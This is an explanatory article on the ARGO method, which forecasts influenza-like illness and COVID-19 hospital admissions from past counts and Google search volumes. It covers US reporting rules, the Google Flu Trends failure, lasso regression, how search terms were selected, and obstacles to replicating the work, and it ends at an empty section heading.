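# Forecasting hospital admissions in epidemics from past counts and Google searches: the ARGO method and its evidence

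## Hospital counts, search data and the forecasting problem

ARGO (AutoRegression with GOogle search data) is a statistical method that uses recent disease counts and the frequency of related Google searches to estimate how much of a disease is circulating. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) introduced it in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* to track influenza in the United States, where official figures ran one to three weeks behind. A 2022 adaptation forecasts how many COVID-19 patients US hospitals will admit over the next one or two weeks.

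Hospital admissions are the number of new patients who enter hospital with a confirmed infection in a day or a week. They matter to planners because every admission takes up a bed and staff time. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, lists healthcare capacity and resource allocation among the decisions that its admissions figures support. But a count covers a period that has already ended, and hospitals need some days to prepare for a surge by calling in extra nurses or postponing planned operations. They face this problem every winter. Twenter (2026) reported in *Hospitalizations rising for flu, COVID and RSV* that admissions for flu, COVID-19 and RSV (another common respiratory virus) were climbing earlier than usual and straining hospitals at the start of December 2026.

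Hospitals can change a staff roster with one or two weeks' notice. Forecasts much further ahead are less dependable. FluSight, the CDC's yearly flu forecasting challenge, combines many teams' forecasts into one, with a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. In 2022–23, the range contained it 86% of the time for forecasts one week ahead and 78% for those four weeks ahead, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*.

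### How US hospitals report admissions

Federal rules for collecting these counts have changed repeatedly since 2020, and the changes are visible in the data. In July 2020, as Fox recounted in *Hospitals to resume sending COVID-19 data to CDC*, the Trump administration told hospitals to send their COVID-19 data to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the CDC's parent department, instead of the CDC. A contractor, TeleTracking Technologies, ran the new system. Collection later moved back to the CDC's National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN). The dates below come from the CDC's *COVID-19 Guidance for Hospital Reporting and FAQs* (2023) and *NHSN Hospital Respiratory Data (HRD) Reporting* (2024).

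| Period | Where hospitals sent figures | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 to mid-December 2022 | HHS system | Mandatory, daily |
| Mid-December 2022 to 10 June 2023 | NHSN | Mandatory, daily |
| 11 June 2023 to April 2024 | NHSN | Mandatory, daily values sent once a week |
| May to October 2024 | NHSN | Voluntary |
| Since November 2024 | NHSN | Mandatory, weekly totals or daily values sent once a week |

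These rules began with COVID-19, and hospitals did not have to report flu admissions until February 2022. Under the current mandate, CMS's *Updates to the Condition of Participation (CoP) Requirements for Hospitals* (2024), a hospital that persistently fails to report can lose its place in Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes.

The months of 2024 when hospital reporting was voluntary leave a gap in the data for models fitted to past counts. The CDC omits them from the historical data in its *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts*. The daily series from the pandemic years also stopped, and Delphi's *Department of Health & Human Services Hospitalizations* gives 30 April 2024 as its last update. A model built on daily values cannot run on today's weekly ones without changes.

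Hospitals count a patient once, on the day of admission, if a test confirmed the infection that day or in the previous 14 days. If the positive result arrives later, the hospital does not have to add the patient, so the count can be too low. The CDC also warns that the admission rate will look too high if a hospital reports everyone currently in its beds instead of only new admissions.

Hospital counts are also published with a delay. A reporting week runs from Sunday to Saturday, and hospitals have until the end of the following Tuesday to submit their data. The CDC publishes preliminary figures on Wednesday and fuller ones on Friday or Saturday, according to *National Healthcare Safety Network Respiratory Hospitalizations*, the data documentation from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University. The first figure for the week of 1–7 December 2024 came out on 11 December. By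 then, the week covered by a one-week forecast, 8–14 December, was already half over. The two-week forecast, for 15–21 December, was the first to cover only future days.

The figures also change after publication, mostly upwards, as late reports come in. Delphi puts the median gap between the lowest and highest published value for a given week at 2%. Delphi's *Overall takeaways*, an analysis of flu admissions from November 2024 to May 2025, reports larger revisions. Only 17% of 1,336 weekly figures for states and territories never changed, and 45% of the rest moved by a tenth or more. Arizona's entire history dropped by half in two releases and then returned to its earlier values. The two analyses measure revisions differently, so their percentages are not exactly comparable, but the second is closer to what a forecaster faces during a flu season.

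Testing a model on data corrected after the forecast date gives it information that nobody had at the time. A fair test uses the figures as they stood on that date.

Delphi compared the first-published flu admissions with the share of emergency department visits that ended in a flu diagnosis. In every location except Louisiana, the emergency department figure available on the forecast date correlated better with the final admissions count than the first admissions count did. A second signal can therefore be useful just by giving a better estimate of current admissions. It is less clear whether Google searches can do the same, since a search is much less closely tied to a hospital admission than a diagnosis is.

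### Predictions, baselines and error measures

Much of the evidence on ARGO concerns influenza-like illness (ILI), an older forecasting target than hospital admissions. CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance* defines ILI as a temperature of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or sore throat. Each week, around 4,000 outpatient providers report how many of their visits fit that definition, and the CDC publishes the share, weighted by state population. The definition requires no laboratory test, so it also includes other infections. COVID-19 worsened this problem and changed when people went to the doctor. FluSight switched its target from ILI to laboratory-confirmed admissions in 2021–22.

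A *nowcast* estimates the current level of disease before the official figure is out. A *forecast* estimates the level at a future date, and the *forecast horizon* is how far ahead that date is. ARGO started as a nowcasting method that estimated ILI for a given week from searches in that week and official reports up to the week before.

The search data come from Google Trends, a public website that reports the relative frequency of a search term. Its figures are not numbers of searches. Google divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period, then rescales the series so that its highest point is 100. A value of 50 therefore means that the term had half the share of searches that it had at its peak. (Google works from a sample, so the same request on two days can return slightly different numbers.)

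An *autoregressive model* predicts a series from its own past values:

$$y_t = \mu + \alpha_1 y_{t-1} + \alpha_2 y_{t-2} + \dots + \alpha_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the count at time $t$, $\mu$ is a constant, the $\alpha$ coefficients are weights estimated from earlier data, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of the count the model doesn't explain. AR7 uses the last seven values. Such a model can project a steady rise or fall, but it responds to a sudden turn only after the turn appears in the count. Yang and colleagues saw this lag in a model with three past values. They found that search data reflected sudden changes sooner but also tended to jump when the public overreacted.

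The *persistence baseline*, or naive model, is even simpler. It assumes that the latest observed value will continue. If a state's hospitals admitted 400 flu patients last week, the forecast is 400 for next week and 400 for the week after. This baseline is harder to beat than it looks. Only six of the 23 models in FluSight's 2021–22 evaluation beat it, and 12 of 18 did so the following season.

Two standard measures give the average miss of a point forecast. With $\hat{y}_t$ for the prediction, $y_t$ for the outcome and $n$ for the number of predictions, the root mean squared error and the mean absolute error are

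$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_t - y_t)^2} \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|\hat{y}_t - y_t|$$

Mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE) are both in the units of the count, but RMSE gives large misses more weight because it squares the errors. If a model misses by 10 admissions in each of three weeks and by 50 in a fourth, its MAE is 20 but its RMSE is about 26. A model that is usually accurate but occasionally far off will therefore look better on MAE than on RMSE.

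Neither measure accounts for a forecast's stated uncertainty. Forecasters use the weighted interval score (WIS) to grade the whole range of a forecast. It adds the width of the prediction intervals to penalties for outcomes that fall outside them. Lower is better, and both vague and overconfident forecasts score worse. Relative WIS divides a forecast's score by the baseline's. In 2021–22 the FluSight ensemble scored 13.86 and the baseline, which assumed no change, scored 16.99. The ensemble's relative WIS was 0.82, or 18% below the baseline. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) still uses relative WIS, with a baseline that carries forward the previous week's admissions.

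### Google Flu Trends

The idea of tracking flu through searches became famous with Google Flu Trends, which Google's philanthropic arm launched in 2008. Its engineers took about 50 million common US queries from 2003 to 2008 and tested each one separately for how well its share of all searches followed the CDC's ILI figures. They kept the 45 queries that did best in combination, added them into a single fraction $Q$, and fitted one line:

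$$\operatorname{logit}(P) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \operatorname{logit}(Q) + \varepsilon$$

$P$ is the share of doctor visits for ILI, and $\operatorname{logit}(x)$ is $\ln\left(x/(1-x)\right)$, which converts a proportion between 0 and 1 to a number on an unlimited scale. The engineers used past ILI figures to estimate the two coefficients. After that, each week's estimate depended only on that week's searches.

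At first, Google Flu Trends' estimates followed the CDC's figures closely and could detect regional outbreaks up to ten days earlier. The service then missed the start of the 2009 flu pandemic, and Google revised the model. From 2011 to 2013 its estimates were persistently too high, and at one point in the 2012–13 season it estimated about twice as many visits for influenza-like illness (ILI) as the CDC recorded.

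In Yang and colleagues' comparison for that season, the persistence baseline missed ILI by 0.325 percentage points on average, while Google Flu Trends missed by about 1.6 points, five times as much. Yet their correlations were nearly identical, at 0.926 for Google and 0.924 for the baseline. A series can rise and fall at roughly the right times while being far too high at the peak, so a strong correlation is weak evidence that an estimate is accurate.

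Lazer, Kennedy, King and colleagues (2014) gave the best-known diagnosis of Google Flu Trends' errors in *The Parable of Google Flu*. They found that its estimate was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. One reason they gave was that if one searches through 50 million queries for those that best match 1,152 data points, some will match by coincidence, perhaps because they happen to peak in winter. Another was that Google's engineers kept changing the search engine, which changed what people typed. Lazer and colleagues also objected that Google had not disclosed its search terms, so outsiders could not replicate the work.

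They compared three predictors. Google Flu Trends alone had a mean absolute error of 0.486, while a model that used only older CDC reports had an error of 0.311. Combining the two lowered the error to 0.232, about a quarter less than with the CDC reports alone.

In late 2013 Google tried to correct for searches prompted by news coverage, and in August 2015 it stopped publishing current estimates. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek, Buckmann and colleagues (2022) later scored the full run of estimates from March 2007 in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*. Google's estimates had a mean absolute error of 0.38 percentage points, against 0.20 for the persistence baseline.

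Yang and colleagues developed ARGO in response to this failure, building on earlier critiques to fix three faults in the original algorithm. Google had not updated the model as new CDC reports arrived, so the estimates drifted. It had merged all its search terms into one variable, so the model could not give less weight to a single term whose link with flu had weakened. It had also not used past flu counts, although flu is seasonal and last week's level is a strong guide to this week's. ARGO refits regularly, weighs each term separately and includes the past counts.

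Because these repairs arrived together, it is hard to tell how much the searches contribute. A model that beats Google Flu Trends may owe its advantage mostly to the past counts, which Google had left out. An autoregressive model with no search data can also beat the persistence baseline, so beating that baseline doesn't show that searches help. The size of the gain also depends heavily on the comparison. Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, reported that searches reduced the errors of a model using CDC data alone by up to 52.7%, about double the reduction that Lazer and colleagues had found. The best test is whether a model with searches beats a good model without them, ideally on data as first published.

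## How ARGO combines past counts and searches

ARGO is a single linear regression whose inputs are past disease counts and search volumes. Yang and colleagues derived it in 2015 from three assumptions about how flu and searching relate to each other. These assumptions also determine when search data can add information to past counts, and the version for hospital admissions violates one of them.

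### The assumptions behind the 2015 model

Let $p_t$ be the share of doctor visits for ILI in week $t$. Yang and colleagues worked with its logit, $y_t = \operatorname{logit}(p_t)$, as Google Flu Trends had done. For searches they used $X_{i,t}$, the logarithm of the search volume for term $i$ in week $t$, because search volumes usually grow exponentially near a peak. They added 0.5 to every volume before taking the logarithm, since a volume can be zero. They made three assumptions.

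1. Flu follows its own past. This week's level is a weighted sum of the last $N$ levels plus a random error: $y_t = \mu_y + \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_j y_{t-j} + \varepsilon_t$, with $\varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$.
2. Searches respond to the current level of flu: $X_t \mid y_t \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_x + y_t\beta,\, Q)$. Here $X_t$ is the list of all search terms in week $t$ and $\beta$ holds one slope per term. The matrix $Q$ describes how large the random errors in the terms are and how closely they move together.
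3. Searches have no other link to flu. Given $y_t$, the searches of week $t$ are independent of the flu levels and the searches of every other week.

Statisticians call this a hidden Markov model. It is "Markov" because the next flu level depends on the past only through the last $N$ levels. It is "hidden" because nobody can observe the current flu level at the time of the estimate, only the searches it produces.

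The past counts, which end at week $t-1$, give a prediction by themselves, $m_t = \mu_y + \sum_j \alpha_j y_{t-j}$, with variance $\sigma^2$. The searches are separate evidence about the same unknown number. Bayes' rule merges the two. Since both distributions are normal, the result is normal as well, with

$$\text{mean} = \frac{m_t/\sigma^2 + \beta^{\mathsf T}Q^{-1}(X_t - \mu_x)}{1/\sigma^2 + \beta^{\mathsf T}Q^{-1}\beta}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{1/\sigma^2 + \beta^{\mathsf T}Q^{-1}\beta}$$

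Everything in the formula for the mean except $m_t$ and $X_t$ is a constant. The mean is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of past counts and current searches, which a linear regression estimates.

With a single search term, the formula reduces to a weighted average of two estimates. Suppose the past counts predict a logit of −3.5 (2.9% of visits) with variance 0.04, and the search term gives −3.1 (4.3%) with variance 0.12. Each estimate is weighted in proportion to one over its variance, so the counts get three quarters of the weight and the search term one quarter. The combined estimate is −3.4 (3.2% of visits), with variance 0.03. A noisier search term would get less weight, leaving the result closer to the prediction from the counts.

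A second search term helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first. Many of ARGO's terms are very similar. Ning, Hussain and Wang (2024), in *Incorporating connectivity among Internet search data for enhanced influenza-like illness tracking*, give "treat flu", "how to treat the flu" and "treat the flu" as examples. If one news story drives up searches for all three, together they provide little more information than one alone.

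The third assumption is the most likely to fail. News coverage can make healthy people search for flu, which raises search volume without changing $y_t$. The model has no input for news, so it treats the extra searches as random error.

### 153 coefficients and 104 weeks

Yang and colleagues did not estimate $\alpha$, $\beta$, $Q$ and $\sigma$ separately. They fitted the weighted sum directly, with 52 weekly lags and 100 search terms:

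$$y_t = \mu + \sum_{j=1}^{52} a_j\, y_{t-j} + \sum_{i=1}^{100} b_i\, X_{i,t} + \epsilon_t$$

The coefficients $a_j$ and $b_i$ have different values from $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_i$ above, so they are written with different letters. In the one-term example, each $a_j$ would be three quarters of the corresponding $\alpha_j$, because the counts get three quarters of the weight.

Fifty-two lags reach back a year, so the regression can use the level in the same season last year as well as last week's. The 100 terms came from Google Correlate, a tool that took a time series and returned the searches that tracked it best. Yang and colleagues gave it ILI figures from January 2004 to 28 March 2009 for their first list and extended the series to 22 May 2010 for the second. The first list included seasonal terms unrelated to illness, such as "march vacation" and "basketball standings". The second, which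 used data that included the off-season outbreak of the 2009 pandemic, contained mostly flu-related terms. Nobody can repeat this step today because Google closed the tool in December 2019 (Ning, Yang and Kou, 2025, *Accurate Estimation of Influenza Epidemics using Google Search Data*, the manual for ARGO's software package).

They refitted the model every week on the latest 104 weeks. Counting the constant $\mu$, it has 153 unknown coefficients but only 104 data points. Ordinary least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared errors, cannot determine them because infinitely many sets of coefficients fit those 104 weeks perfectly.

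For example, suppose there is only one past week, when the value to be predicted was 2 and two inputs both equalled 1. The coefficient pairs (2, 0), (0, 2) and (100, −98) all reproduce that value exactly, so the past fit gives no reason to prefer any of them. If the first input rises to 1.1 the next week and the second stays at 1, the three pairs predict 2.2, 2.0 and 12.

### How the lasso chooses

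The lasso is a form of regression that Robert Tibshirani introduced in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection* (1996). It adds a charge for the absolute size of each coefficient, also called an L1 penalty. ARGO minimises

$$\sum_{t}\left(y_t - \mu - \sum_{j=1}^{52} a_j y_{t-j} - \sum_{i=1}^{100} b_i X_{i,t}\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\sum_{j=1}^{52}|a_j| + \sum_{i=1}^{100}|b_i|\right)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In the small example above, the penalty is $198\lambda$ for the pair (100, −98) and only $2\lambda$ for (2, 0), so the lasso rejects the extreme solution.

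The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand if the inputs are standardised (each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and uncorrelated. The problem then splits into a separate one for each coefficient. Write $z$ for the least-squares coefficient and $\kappa$ for the threshold that follows from $\lambda$. The lasso picks the $b$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(b - z)^2 + \kappa|b|$$

For positive $b$, the slope of this expression is $b - z + \kappa$, which is zero at $b = z - \kappa$. If $z$ is smaller than $\kappa$, that solution is negative, and the minimum is at zero instead. Lecture slides from ETH Zurich give the general rule, known as soft-thresholding: $\hat b = \operatorname{sign}(z)\max(|z| - \kappa,\, 0)$.

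The table shows an example with three uncorrelated inputs, whose least-squares coefficients are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.05, and a threshold of 0.10. For comparison, the last column shows ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients (an L2 penalty). Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University show that ridge divides every coefficient by the same number when the inputs are uncorrelated. The table uses 7/6 so that both methods give the same value for the largest coefficient.

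| Least squares | Lasso, threshold 0.10 | Ridge, divided by 7/6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 |

The third input shows why the lasso drops variables. Keeping its coefficient at 0.05 would add 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the penalty, while setting it to zero worsens the fit by only ½ × 0.05² = 0.00125. Ridge never shrinks a coefficient all the way to zero, because its squared penalty becomes negligible as the coefficient gets small.

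The lasso also shrinks the useful coefficient, from 0.70 to 0.60. If that input is two standard deviations above its mean, the lasso predicts a rise of 1.2, while least squares would predict 1.4. A heavy penalty therefore pulls forecasts towards the average, which is a problem near the peak of an epidemic.

ARGO's real inputs are strongly correlated, so no such simple formula applies. If two search terms are identical, coefficients of 0.6 and 0 incur the same penalty as 0.3 and 0.3 and give the same predictions. With near-duplicates, small changes in the data can shift the weight from one term to the other. This does little harm to the forecast, but it means a term's coefficient is a poor guide to its usefulness. To address this, Ning, Hussain and Wang developed a variant, ARGO-C, which first groups terms that move together and then adds a penalty on each group as a whole.

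The 2015 model kept an average of 14 of its 100 search terms each week. The calendar terms on the first list often had a coefficient of zero. Yang and colleagues noted that fewer search terms remain useful once the model includes past counts, so part of what a search term seems to contribute on its own is already in last week's count.

### Setting the penalty and refitting

ARGO also chooses $\lambda$ from the data, using ten-fold cross-validation. It splits the training weeks into ten parts, fits the model on nine, measures the error on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served once as the test. The source code of the R package, *Construct ARGO object*, takes the largest $\lambda$ whose error lies within one standard error of the lowest, which gives a sparser model than the $\lambda$ with the lowest error.

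Cross-validation on 104 points is noisy, so Yang and colleagues wanted to tune as few settings as possible. They compared five kinds of penalty on data from January 2007 to March 2009, before their test period began. The errors below are relative to the persistence baseline, and the last column is the correlation between the estimated and actual week-to-week changes.

| Penalty | Relative RMSE | Relative MAE | Correlation of changes |
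|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, one $\lambda$ for counts and searches | 0.644 | 0.678 | 0.779 |
| Lasso, separate $\lambda$s | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.708 |
| Ridge, one penalty | 1.165 | 1.223 | 0.828 |
| Ridge, separate penalties | 1.010 | 1.149 | 0.845 |
| Lasso and ridge mixed (elastic net) | 0.669 | 0.738 | 0.814 |

With the same inputs, a lasso model had errors a third lower than the baseline's, while a ridge model had higher errors than the baseline. The choice of penalty therefore matters at least as much as many choices about data. Ridge followed the weekly changes slightly better, but it got the level wrong because it has to keep a little of every input, including useless ones. The simplest lasso had the lowest errors, and Yang and colleagues adopted it.

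Refitting every week lets ARGO shift weight between past counts and searches. When the pandemic flu strain appeared in spring 2009, outside the normal season, past counts pulled ARGO's estimate down towards the usual level for that time of year, making it too low. The next week's refit moved weight from the counts to the searches. This correction comes only after an error has entered the data, and it is limited because each refit adds only one new week to two years of training data.

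### Choosing search terms for COVID-19 admissions

Wang, Ma and colleagues (*COVID-19 hospitalizations forecasts using internet search data*, 2022) adapted ARGO to daily COVID-19 hospital admissions for the United States, the 50 states and Washington DC. Because COVID-19 had no long history to match with searches and Google Correlate was no longer available, they had to build their own list of search terms. They borrowed several steps from an ARGO model of COVID-19 deaths (Ma and Yang, *COVID-19 Forecasts Using Internet Search Information in the United States*, 2021).

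The list of candidate searches began with 129 flu-related searches from earlier ARGO studies, with the words for flu replaced by "coronavirus" and "COVID-19". Adding terms from Google's page on coronavirus searches and the related queries that Google Trends suggests for each term brought the list to 256.

The next step removes outliers. Google Trends works from samples, so a daily series contains spikes and drops that don't reflect changes in what people searched for. Wang and colleagues removed values more than three standard deviations from the average of the previous seven days. Ma and Yang, in an earlier filter, treated low values as outliers more readily than high ones. They reasoned that a sudden rise in searches is more likely to be real than a sudden drop, which often means that Google had too few searches to report. Any value below the 1st percentile was an outlier, but a high value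 was an outlier only if it was above the 99.9th percentile and also three standard deviations above the past week's average. The filter replaced both kinds with the average of the previous three days.

Wang and colleagues then chose a "best lag" for each of the 256 terms, the number of days by which its searches run ahead of admissions. They fitted a separate simple regression of national admissions on the term's search volume for every lag from 4 to 35 days, using the 153 days from 1 August to 31 December 2020, and chose the lag with the smallest squared error. They kept only the eleven terms whose lagged series had a correlation above 0.5 with admissions over the same period, and smoothed those series with a seven-day moving average.

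| Best lag | Terms |
|---|---|
| 4 days | how long covid-19; contagious coronavirus; coronavirus vaccine; how long contagious; loss of smell |
| 7 days | cough; pneumonia; covid-19 vaccine; symptoms of the covid-19 |
| 9 days | loss of taste |
| 21 days | sinus |

Wang and colleagues suggest that this order arises because people who feel ill search for general symptoms first, then for specific ones such as loss of smell once they develop. Some of the lags don't fit this explanation well. Loss of taste and loss of smell usually occur together, yet their lags differ by five days, and the 21-day lag for "sinus" is hard to connect with the course of an infection.

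Five of the eleven lags also equal 4 days, the shortest allowed, so searches for those terms may run fewer than 4 days ahead of admissions.

The best lag for a search term also changes a lot with the target and the period. A table in *COVID-19 and Influenza Joint Forecasts Using Internet Search Information* (2022) gives lags for search terms against COVID-19 cases and deaths from April to June 2020, and it includes five of the eleven terms for admissions.

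| Term | Lag to cases (April–June 2020) | Lag to admissions (August–December 2020) | Lag to deaths (April–June 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 4 | 7 | 24 |
| How long covid-19 | 6 | 4 | 21 |
| Symptoms of the covid-19 | 16 | 7 | 21 |
| Coronavirus vaccine | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Covid-19 vaccine | 34 | 7 | 7 |

The lags for "cough" follow the expected order of positive test, admission, then death. The lags for "Covid-19 vaccine" do not, since searches for it cannot plausibly precede cases by 34 days and deaths by 7. A regression over a few months will find some lag at which two smooth curves line up, even if they are unrelated. US admissions rose through most of the autumn of 2020, so any search that grew steadily over those months had a good chance of passing a correlation test. Interest in vaccines grew then as trial results came out and the first vaccination campaign approached. This is a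 smaller version of the coincidence problem that Lazer and colleagues found in Google Flu Trends.

The selection did at least use only data from before 2021, the test year, so it cannot have benefited from the admissions the model later had to predict.

### The admissions equation

On day $T$, the model forecasts admissions $l$ days ahead in region $r$ as

$$\begin{aligned}\hat y_{T+l,r} = {} & \mu + \sum_{i=0}^{6} a_i\, y_{T-i,r} + \sum_{j} b_j\, c_{T+l-j,r} + \sum_{n} g_n\, y_{T,n} \\ & + f\, v_{T+l-q,r} + \sum_{k=1}^{11} h_k\, X_{k,T+l-\hat O_k} + \sum_{d=1}^{6} u_d\, D_{d,T+l}\end{aligned}$$

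Here $y$ is daily admissions, $c$ new confirmed cases, $v$ the vaccinated share of the population and $X_k$ the search volume for term $k$. The index $n$ runs over the states that border $r$, and $D_{d,T+l}$ equals 1 if the target day is weekday $d$ and 0 otherwise. The lags $j$, $q$ and $\hat O_k$ are the numbers of days between the target day and the cases, vaccination figures and searches that the model uses, respectively. The constant $\mu$ and the coefficients $a$, $b$, $g$, $f$, $h$ and $u$ differ by region. The table lists the days each input comes from and its number of coefficients in the national model.

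| Input | Days it comes from | National coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | the latest seven days | 7 |
| Confirmed cases | 7 and 28 days before the target day | 2 |
| Admissions in neighbouring states | day $T$ | none; one per neighbour in a state's model |
| Vaccinated share | 7 days before the target day | 1 |
| Searches | the term's best lag before the target day | 11 |
| Weekday | the target day | 6 |

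The national model thus has 27 coefficients and a constant. Six day-of-week terms are enough because the constant covers the seventh day. Hospitals admit and report differently on weekends, and without these terms the model would treat each Monday's change in counts as a change in the epidemic.

Each forecast distance has its own set of coefficients. Every Monday from 4 January to 27 December 2021, Wang and colleagues fitted 14 equations for each of 52 regions, one for each day from one to 14 days ahead. They added the forecasts for days 1 to 7 to get the one-week forecast, and those for days 8 to 14 to get the two-week forecast. For the first Monday, these covered 5–11 January and 12–18 January. If each daily forecast is off by 500 admissions, the weekly total is typically off by about 1,300 when the errors are independent, but by 3,500 when all seven forecasts are too low. At turning points,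 when the forecasts matter most, the daily errors tend to go in the same direction, which makes the weekly totals least reliable.

The equation also uses admissions on day $T$. That count is available in a test on past data, but in a live forecast made on a Monday, the day is not over and hospitals have not yet reported its admissions.

The search inputs $X_k$ have no region label because Wang and colleagues used national search volumes in every state's model. Google Trends data for small states are sparse and noisy. Each state's model therefore uses the same eleven search series, with its own coefficients. If an outbreak starts in Florida, searches there can raise the Florida forecast only by raising the national volumes, so any state-specific information must come from Florida's own admissions and cases and its neighbours' admissions. Ma and Yang had earlier used state searches to forecast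 deaths, giving two thirds of the weight to the state's own figure and one third to its region's.

### Nine effective days

The training window is 56 days, but the model does not treat those days equally. With $\lambda$ as the common penalty, the coefficients minimise

$$\sum_{s=T-55}^{T} 0.8^{\,T-s+1}\,\left(y_{s,r} - \hat y_{s,r}\right)^2 + \lambda\,\left(\text{sum of absolute coefficients}\right)$$

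where $s$ is the day whose admissions the model tries to reproduce. Each day back multiplies the weight by 0.8. An error from a week ago counts about a fifth as much as one from today, and an error from three weeks ago less than a hundredth. The latest seven days hold 79% of the total weight and the latest 14 hold 96%. The other six weeks of the window share the remaining 4%.

A standard way to express this is the effective number of observations, the number of equally weighted days that would give an average of the same precision:

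$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_s w_s\right)^2}{\sum_s w_s^2} \approx \frac{1 + 0.8}{1 - 0.8} = 9$$

The national model therefore estimates 27 coefficients from the equivalent of nine days of data, or about three coefficients per effective observation. The 2015 model estimated about one and a half coefficients per week of data. The figure of nine days is, if anything, too high, because the formula assumes that errors on different days are independent, which they are not in an epidemic.

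Least squares would still have a solution, since there are 56 days and only 28 unknowns, but it could fit the last week or two almost exactly, including every reporting quirk, and would then carry those quirks into the forecast. The lasso prevents this, so the result depends heavily on $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is small, the model fits noise, and if it is large, the model drops most of its inputs and keeps little more than recent admissions.

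Wang and colleagues set one $\lambda$ for all inputs by ten-fold cross-validation, so each fold contains five or six days. If the folds are random, as they are by default in glmnet, which the ARGO package uses, the days just before and after a held-out day usually remain in the training data. Daily admissions change gradually, so the held-out day is fairly easy to predict. A penalty that seems right for this task may be too light for the harder one of forecasting ten days ahead.

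Because the decay gives little weight to data more than two weeks old, the model can adjust to a new variant or a sudden wave much faster than one that weights two months of data equally. Ma and Yang used the same 56 days for deaths without any decay, fitting 40 coefficients and a constant. Their model was less affected by daily noise but would have adjusted more slowly to a change.

### When the searches lose their lead

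The model can use a search term's best lag only if the search data already exist. For example, the term "loss of smell" has a best lag of 4 days. To forecast admissions three days from now, the model uses yesterday's searches, but to forecast ten days from now, it would need searches from six days in the future. The equation therefore uses the lag $\hat O_k = \max(O_k, l)$, where $O_k$ is the best lag and $l$ is the forecast distance. For a ten-day forecast, the lag for "loss of smell" becomes 10 days, so the model uses today's searches.

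The table shows which day's searches enter the equation, counted from the day of the forecast.

| Forecast distance | 4-day terms (5) | 7-day terms (4) | Loss of taste (9 days) | Sinus (21 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1 day ago | 4 days ago | 6 days ago | 18 days ago |
| 7 days | today | today | 2 days ago | 14 days ago |
| 10 days | today | today | today | 11 days ago |
| 14 days | today | today | today | 7 days ago |

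Five of the eleven search terms can be used at their best lag only for the first four days of the forecast. From day 8, nine terms are past their best lag, and from day 10 only "sinus", the term with the least believable lag, can still be used at its best. In the second week, the model therefore mostly relates today's searches to admissions at longer lags, which fitted less well when the lags were chosen. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that searches become less informative for longer forecasts. They rely on the lasso to move weight to the other inputs, but confirmed cases have a similar limit, since their 7-day lag also lengthens to match the forecast.

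Smoothing also removes some of the searches' lead over admissions. A moving average over the latest seven days is centred three days in the past. Because the lags were chosen before smoothing, a term with a nominal lag of 4 days uses searches that are on average seven days older than the admissions they should predict. This assumes that the average uses no later data, as must be the case in a live forecast.

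For deaths, where the lag is 24 days, "cough" would keep its full lead for more than three weeks. Admissions come much sooner after infection, so searches can't lead them by as long.

### What the admissions model changes

The 2015 derivation does not carry over to this equation. Its third assumption is that searches in a given week depend only on flu in that week. If searches likewise depended only on the same day's admissions, they would be noisy signals of counts already in the model, including today's. They would then add nothing to a forecast of tomorrow's admissions. Searches helped the flu model because the CDC had not yet published the current week's figure.

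The admissions model already takes the current count as an input, so searches can contribute only if people search before they reach hospital, or if the latest counts are late or wrong. *Longitudinal Association of COVID-19 Hospitalization and Death with Online Search* (2023) offers independent support for a lead in searches, reporting that searches for loss of smell or taste consistently ran ahead of COVID-19 hospitalisations and deaths over several years. A better theoretical model would treat infections as the hidden quantity, with searches following after a few days and admissions after a few more. Wang and colleagues did not derive their equation from such a model, so its linear form is a practical choice that has to be justified by its results.

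The 2015 flu model looked back 52 weeks, so it could pick up the flu season. The admissions model looks back seven days and does not model seasons, because COVID-19 had only one year of history. The flu model used logits and logarithms, while the admissions model uses plain counts and search volumes, so it can produce a negative forecast for a small state with few patients. The admissions model also adds four inputs that are not part of the hidden Markov model: cases, neighbouring states, vaccination and weekdays. Any improvement over a plain autoregressive model could come from one of these inputs or from the decay weights instead of from the searches.

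### Obstacles to replication

Anyone rebuilding the admissions model from the published article would find contradictory numbers of search terms. The forecasting equation sums over 11 terms, but the equation for estimating the coefficients sums over 5. The list of coefficients for the second equation has 11, which suggests that the 5 is an error. The number of terms matters because it changes how many coefficients the model must estimate from the data. With 5 terms, it would have 21 national coefficients instead of 27.

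The correlation cut-off for choosing search terms is also uncertain. The article gives 0.5 and the preprint of February 2022, *COVID-19 Hospitalizations Forecasts Using Internet Search Data*, gives 0.6, yet both select the same 11 terms. Both give the data period as 15 July 2020 to 15 January 2021, but the tests continue until the end of December 2021, so the end date is probably a mistake for January 2022.

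The R package reproduces the flu versions of ARGO, but its main function has no setting for decay weights, so a user would have to change the code to give recent days more influence. Wang and colleagues deposited their data and code in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive. That is a better starting point for anyone repeating the work, because the code will show which of the printed versions the team ran.

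## Retrospective tests on hospital admissions

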